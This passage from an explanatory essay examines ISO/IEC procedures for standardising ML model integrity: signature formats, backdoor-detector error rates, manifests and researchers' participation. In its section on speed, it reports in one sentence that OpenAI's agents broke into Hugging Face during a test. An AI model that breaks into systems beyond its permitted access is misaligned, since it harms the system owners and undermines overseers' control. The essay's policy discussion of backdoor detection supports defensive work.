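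From October 2026, proposals also have to fit the committee's strategic business plan, although ISO (2026) notes that a deviation is no obstacle to approval if the proposer explains it. Finding five countries willing to supply experts will probably be harder, because a country may support a requirement on manifests but have nobody available to work on it for three years.

A Technical Specification skips the enquiry stage but can still contain requirements. It suits methods that are still changing, such as a procedure for measuring a backdoor detector's error rates. The committee can later turn it into an International Standard by a two-thirds vote followed by the usual stages, much as ETSI upgraded its own specification. Until then, a buyer might have to choose between competing specifications.

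#### Adopting an outside specification

JTC 1 used to turn other organisations' specifications into ISO/IEC standards through a procedure called PAS transposition. For example, the industry consortium OASIS wrote a format for exchanging security advisories, which became ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) through this procedure. The 2026 Directives replaced PAS transposition and ISO's "fast-track" procedure with a single Adoption Process. PAS now refers only to a type of document, the Publicly Available Specification.

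Under the Adoption Process, any participating country can propose an existing document if the organisation that published it agrees. OpenSSF's format for model signatures is an obvious candidate. The committee holds a four-week vote on whether to start, and the document then goes directly to the 12-week enquiry vote. Publication takes another six weeks, so the fixed periods total only 22 weeks. An organisation that expects to submit several documents can apply to become a "Recognized Submitter". This requires an extra eight-week ballot, and the status initially lasts two years.

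This route is fast because the committee does not change the text. If the enquiry shows that the document needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer has allowed for a move to the normal procedure. For example, if the vote succeeds but several countries insist that the signature format reject self-signed certificates, the committee can either publish the format without that rule and keep the comment for a later revision, or give up the fast route.

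A format also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If ISO and IEC adopted OpenSSF's specification, one supplier could claim conformity for its signatures while another kept shipping unsigned models. The engineer would still need a second document that requires signing and checking.

If ETSI agreed, adopting EN 304 223 would supply duties as well as a text. But an adopted document must follow only the Directives' rules on patents, trade names, copyright and neutrality towards conformity assessment. The other drafting rules, including the one on verifiability, are recommended. This weakness in the process matters for EN 304 223 because ETSI's requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks could enter an ISO/IEC standard unchanged, although a committee writing its own text would have to reject it under the verifiability rule.

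Adopted standards can also fall behind their sources, because the adoption process has to start again whenever the original organisation wants ISO and IEC to publish a new version. ISO/IEC 5962, for example, already lacks the AI fields in newer versions of SPDX. A signature format would need a plan for avoiding the same problem.

A Publicly Available Specification is the quickest option. When the market urgently needs a document, the chair can start an eight-week ballot on an outside text, which needs only a simple majority to pass. The specification may contain requirements, but ISO and IEC withdraw it if the committee doesn't convert it into another type of document within six years. For model signing, six years may be long enough to learn whether suppliers use the format.

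#### Adding fields to ISO/IEC 25623

SC 42 already has a project that could hold some of this information. ISO/IEC 25623 will be a framework for describing machine learning models, and ISO/IEC intends it to make models easier to manage and use throughout their life cycle. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) requested a ballot on the idea at its data working group's suggestion. The ballot opened on 20 November, and ISO/IEC registered the approved project on 29 April 2025. The project was still at that first stage in May 2026.

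If ISO and IEC apply the new time limits to this project, SC 42 has to reach the enquiry stage by the end of October 2027 and the approval stage by the end of April 2028. Publication could then follow by about October 2028.

The framework could include fields for each file's hash, the supplier's public key and the starting model. These seem to fit the current scope, and a supplier that filled them in would give the hospital most of what it needs to check a file. Requiring the hospital to carry out the check is harder to fit in, since the scope covers describing models, not operating them. The working draft stage is a good time to ask for the fields, because no other country has voted on the text yet. The working group specialises in data, so it may need someone to explain why a hash stored on the same server as the file proves little.

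ISO/IEC 24970, on event logging, is the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 project closest to runtime monitoring. At the same October 2024 meeting, the subcommittee clarified that the standard would describe common logging capabilities and provide requirements and guidance on how to structure the information. That scope could include recording which version of a model was running, but it has much less room for an alarm deadline, which would probably need a revision or a separate project.

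The engineer's two aims therefore call for different routes. Adoption is the best way to get a common signature format soon, while ISO/IEC 25623 could make suppliers' descriptions of their models consistent. A requirement to verify a manifest before loading a model needs a new standard or a Technical Specification, and the Technical Specification would probably be published at least a year earlier.

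### Is ISO too slow for machine learning?

According to ISO27001security, a standard takes three years or more to prepare, agree and release, while the risks of AI change daily. The final draft of ISO/IEC 27090, for example, dates from June 2026. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but it was too late to make technical changes to the standard to deal with this kind of incident. A proposal on AI agents submitted in January 2027 would lead to a standard in about 2031 if it took as long as ISO/IEC 27090 did.

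The same post adds, in partial defence, that ISO improves its standards in later editions and that the best of them become stable foundations. Committees can begin revising a standard while the current version is still at the enquiry stage, and they can bring its stability date forward. If there is an urgent question about how to apply a published text, the responsible group has four weeks to issue a clarification, which can't add or change a requirement.

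Speed also matters less for some kinds of integrity than for others. SHA-256 is more than twenty years old, and comparing a model file with a signed hash will very probably still make sense in 2031, but a list of attacks on language models may be out of date within months. The Directives allow committees to maintain some standards as databases, or to appoint a maintenance agency for documents that need frequent changes. A committee could put the requirement to test in a long-lived standard and keep the list of attacks in a database.

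Updating a standard quickly conflicts with keeping it stable. A supplier that designs its release process around a standard wants the standard to stay the same for several years. If the hash format or the definition of an approved configuration changed every six months, suppliers would spend much of their time updating paperwork and hospitals would have to rewrite their contracts.

### Fixing a method too early

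A committee that moved faster could also choose the wrong method. If it had required backdoor detectors based on weight statistics after their near-perfect scores in two TrojAI rounds, suppliers would have had to buy a tool that did much worse in another round on the same type of model. Laboratories would have trained staff to use it and certification bodies would have written procedures around it, so all three would have had a reason to oppose replacing it.

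This is a strong objection to naming a detector in an International Standard, and the Directives partly reflect it by stating that committees should avoid stifling innovation. It applies less to a requirement to publish error rates, which leaves the choice of detector open. A committee could first publish the procedure for measuring those rates as a Technical Specification and see whether different laboratories get the same results.

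The objection is weak for hashes and signatures, which the software industry has used for decades. Waiting also leaves hospitals without a common method, so each writes its own test, suppliers can't compare the demands of different customers, and the hospitals with the least expertise get the weakest tests. For training and behavioural integrity, a Technical Specification seems a better compromise than waiting for the science to mature or requiring one of today's tools.

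### The influence of large companies

Each country has one vote, but the experts in a working group write the text that the countries vote on. An expert who spends one day a week on a project for three years works about 140 days, which costs €70,000 at €500 a day. A company that sells models can treat this as a business expense, but a hospital that buys 40 AI products, any of which could have its own standard, can hardly afford to take part in developing even one standard.

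A committee may limit how many experts each country appoints, but a company with offices in ten countries could still have employees in the same working group through ten national bodies. Experts are supposed to act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of the country or organisation that appointed them. But experts who work for a company that sells models will know how much a strict requirement would cost their employer.

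The danger is greatest where suppliers' and buyers' interests differ. Both want a common signature format, so it matters little that employees of NVIDIA, Google and HiddenLayer introduced the OpenSSF format. But they may disagree about whether a customer can refuse an update or whether a supplier must publish its detector's false alarm rate. If no hospital sends an expert, the supplier's preference can become the default because nobody objects.

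There are some safeguards. National bodies must take account of all relevant interests in their country. The host of a meeting can't charge participants a fee, and should let people join face-to-face meetings remotely where practical. Committees can also meet entirely online. Money isn't the only source of influence, either. A well-prepared text, such as OWASP's contribution to ISO/IEC 27090, can have more influence than ten experts who arrive without one.

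These safeguards help people who already have time to take part, but don't pay for anyone's time. A public fund for experts from hospitals, universities and consumer groups would do more to balance a working group than another rule about impartiality.

### Overlapping standards

A supplier of AI systems in Europe may already have to read ISO/IEC 27090, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, which cover many of the same attacks. Another standard on model integrity could add a fourth list of attacks. Conflicting definitions would be worse than repetition, because a supplier could conform to one standard while breaching another. This could happen if one standard counted a changed system prompt as a configuration change and another counted it as input data.

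ISO and IEC have rules meant to prevent overlapping standards. Before a proposal goes to ballot, the committee's chair and secretariat must assess how it relates to existing work. Committees in related fields must exchange drafts. The Adoption Process is also meant to avoid writing a new text where a good one exists. But these rules work best inside ISO and IEC, and much of the overlap involves ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and NIST. The MOSAIC group, which dates from April 2026, is one response to this overlap.

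Some overlap between standards is harmless, since a supplier can use EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 together without contradiction as long as both standards define their terms in the same way. The proposer of a standard on model integrity could help by reusing existing definitions where possible and writing new provisions only for checks that existing standards lack, such as comparing a running model with a list of approved versions.

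### How an outside researcher can take part

The most effective way for a researcher to influence a standard is to join the committee in their country that follows SC 27 or SC 42. The national body can then appoint the researcher as an expert in the international working group that writes the working drafts. A researcher who wants to change a definition should join at this stage, before several countries have based their positions on it.

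People with less time can comment on a public draft through their national body. The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 cost €74.40 in Germany (ISO/IEC, 2025), roughly a third of the price of the final draft. Criticism is more useful when it comes with replacement wording. Someone who finds the clause on poisoning weak, for example, could propose adding "The supplier shall record who labelled each training item", which the committee can accept or reject without having to guess what would satisfy the commenter.

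A researcher can also work through an organisation that has a formal liaison with the committee. A category A liaison lets a non-profit organisation with members across the world or a large region propose new standards, comment on drafts and appoint experts. Category C is for non-profit organisations that contribute to a single working group, and their representatives can help with the drafting but can't lead the project. Neither type of organisation can vote. The head of a working group can also invite a specialist as a guest to at most two meetings. Someone who had run one of TrojAI's test rounds, for instance, could explain there how to build a fair set of backdoored models.

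Researchers who join a committee may not comment publicly on what others said or proposed in meetings, and ISO and IEC own the copyright in the drafts. Researchers keep the rights to material they wrote before joining, so they can publish a test method first and then offer it to the committee.

Contributing to an open project is the easiest way to start. Anyone can suggest an addition to OWASP's AI Exchange, and its text has already reached standards committees. A researcher cannot control what a committee does with the suggestion, but other people can use it in the meantime.
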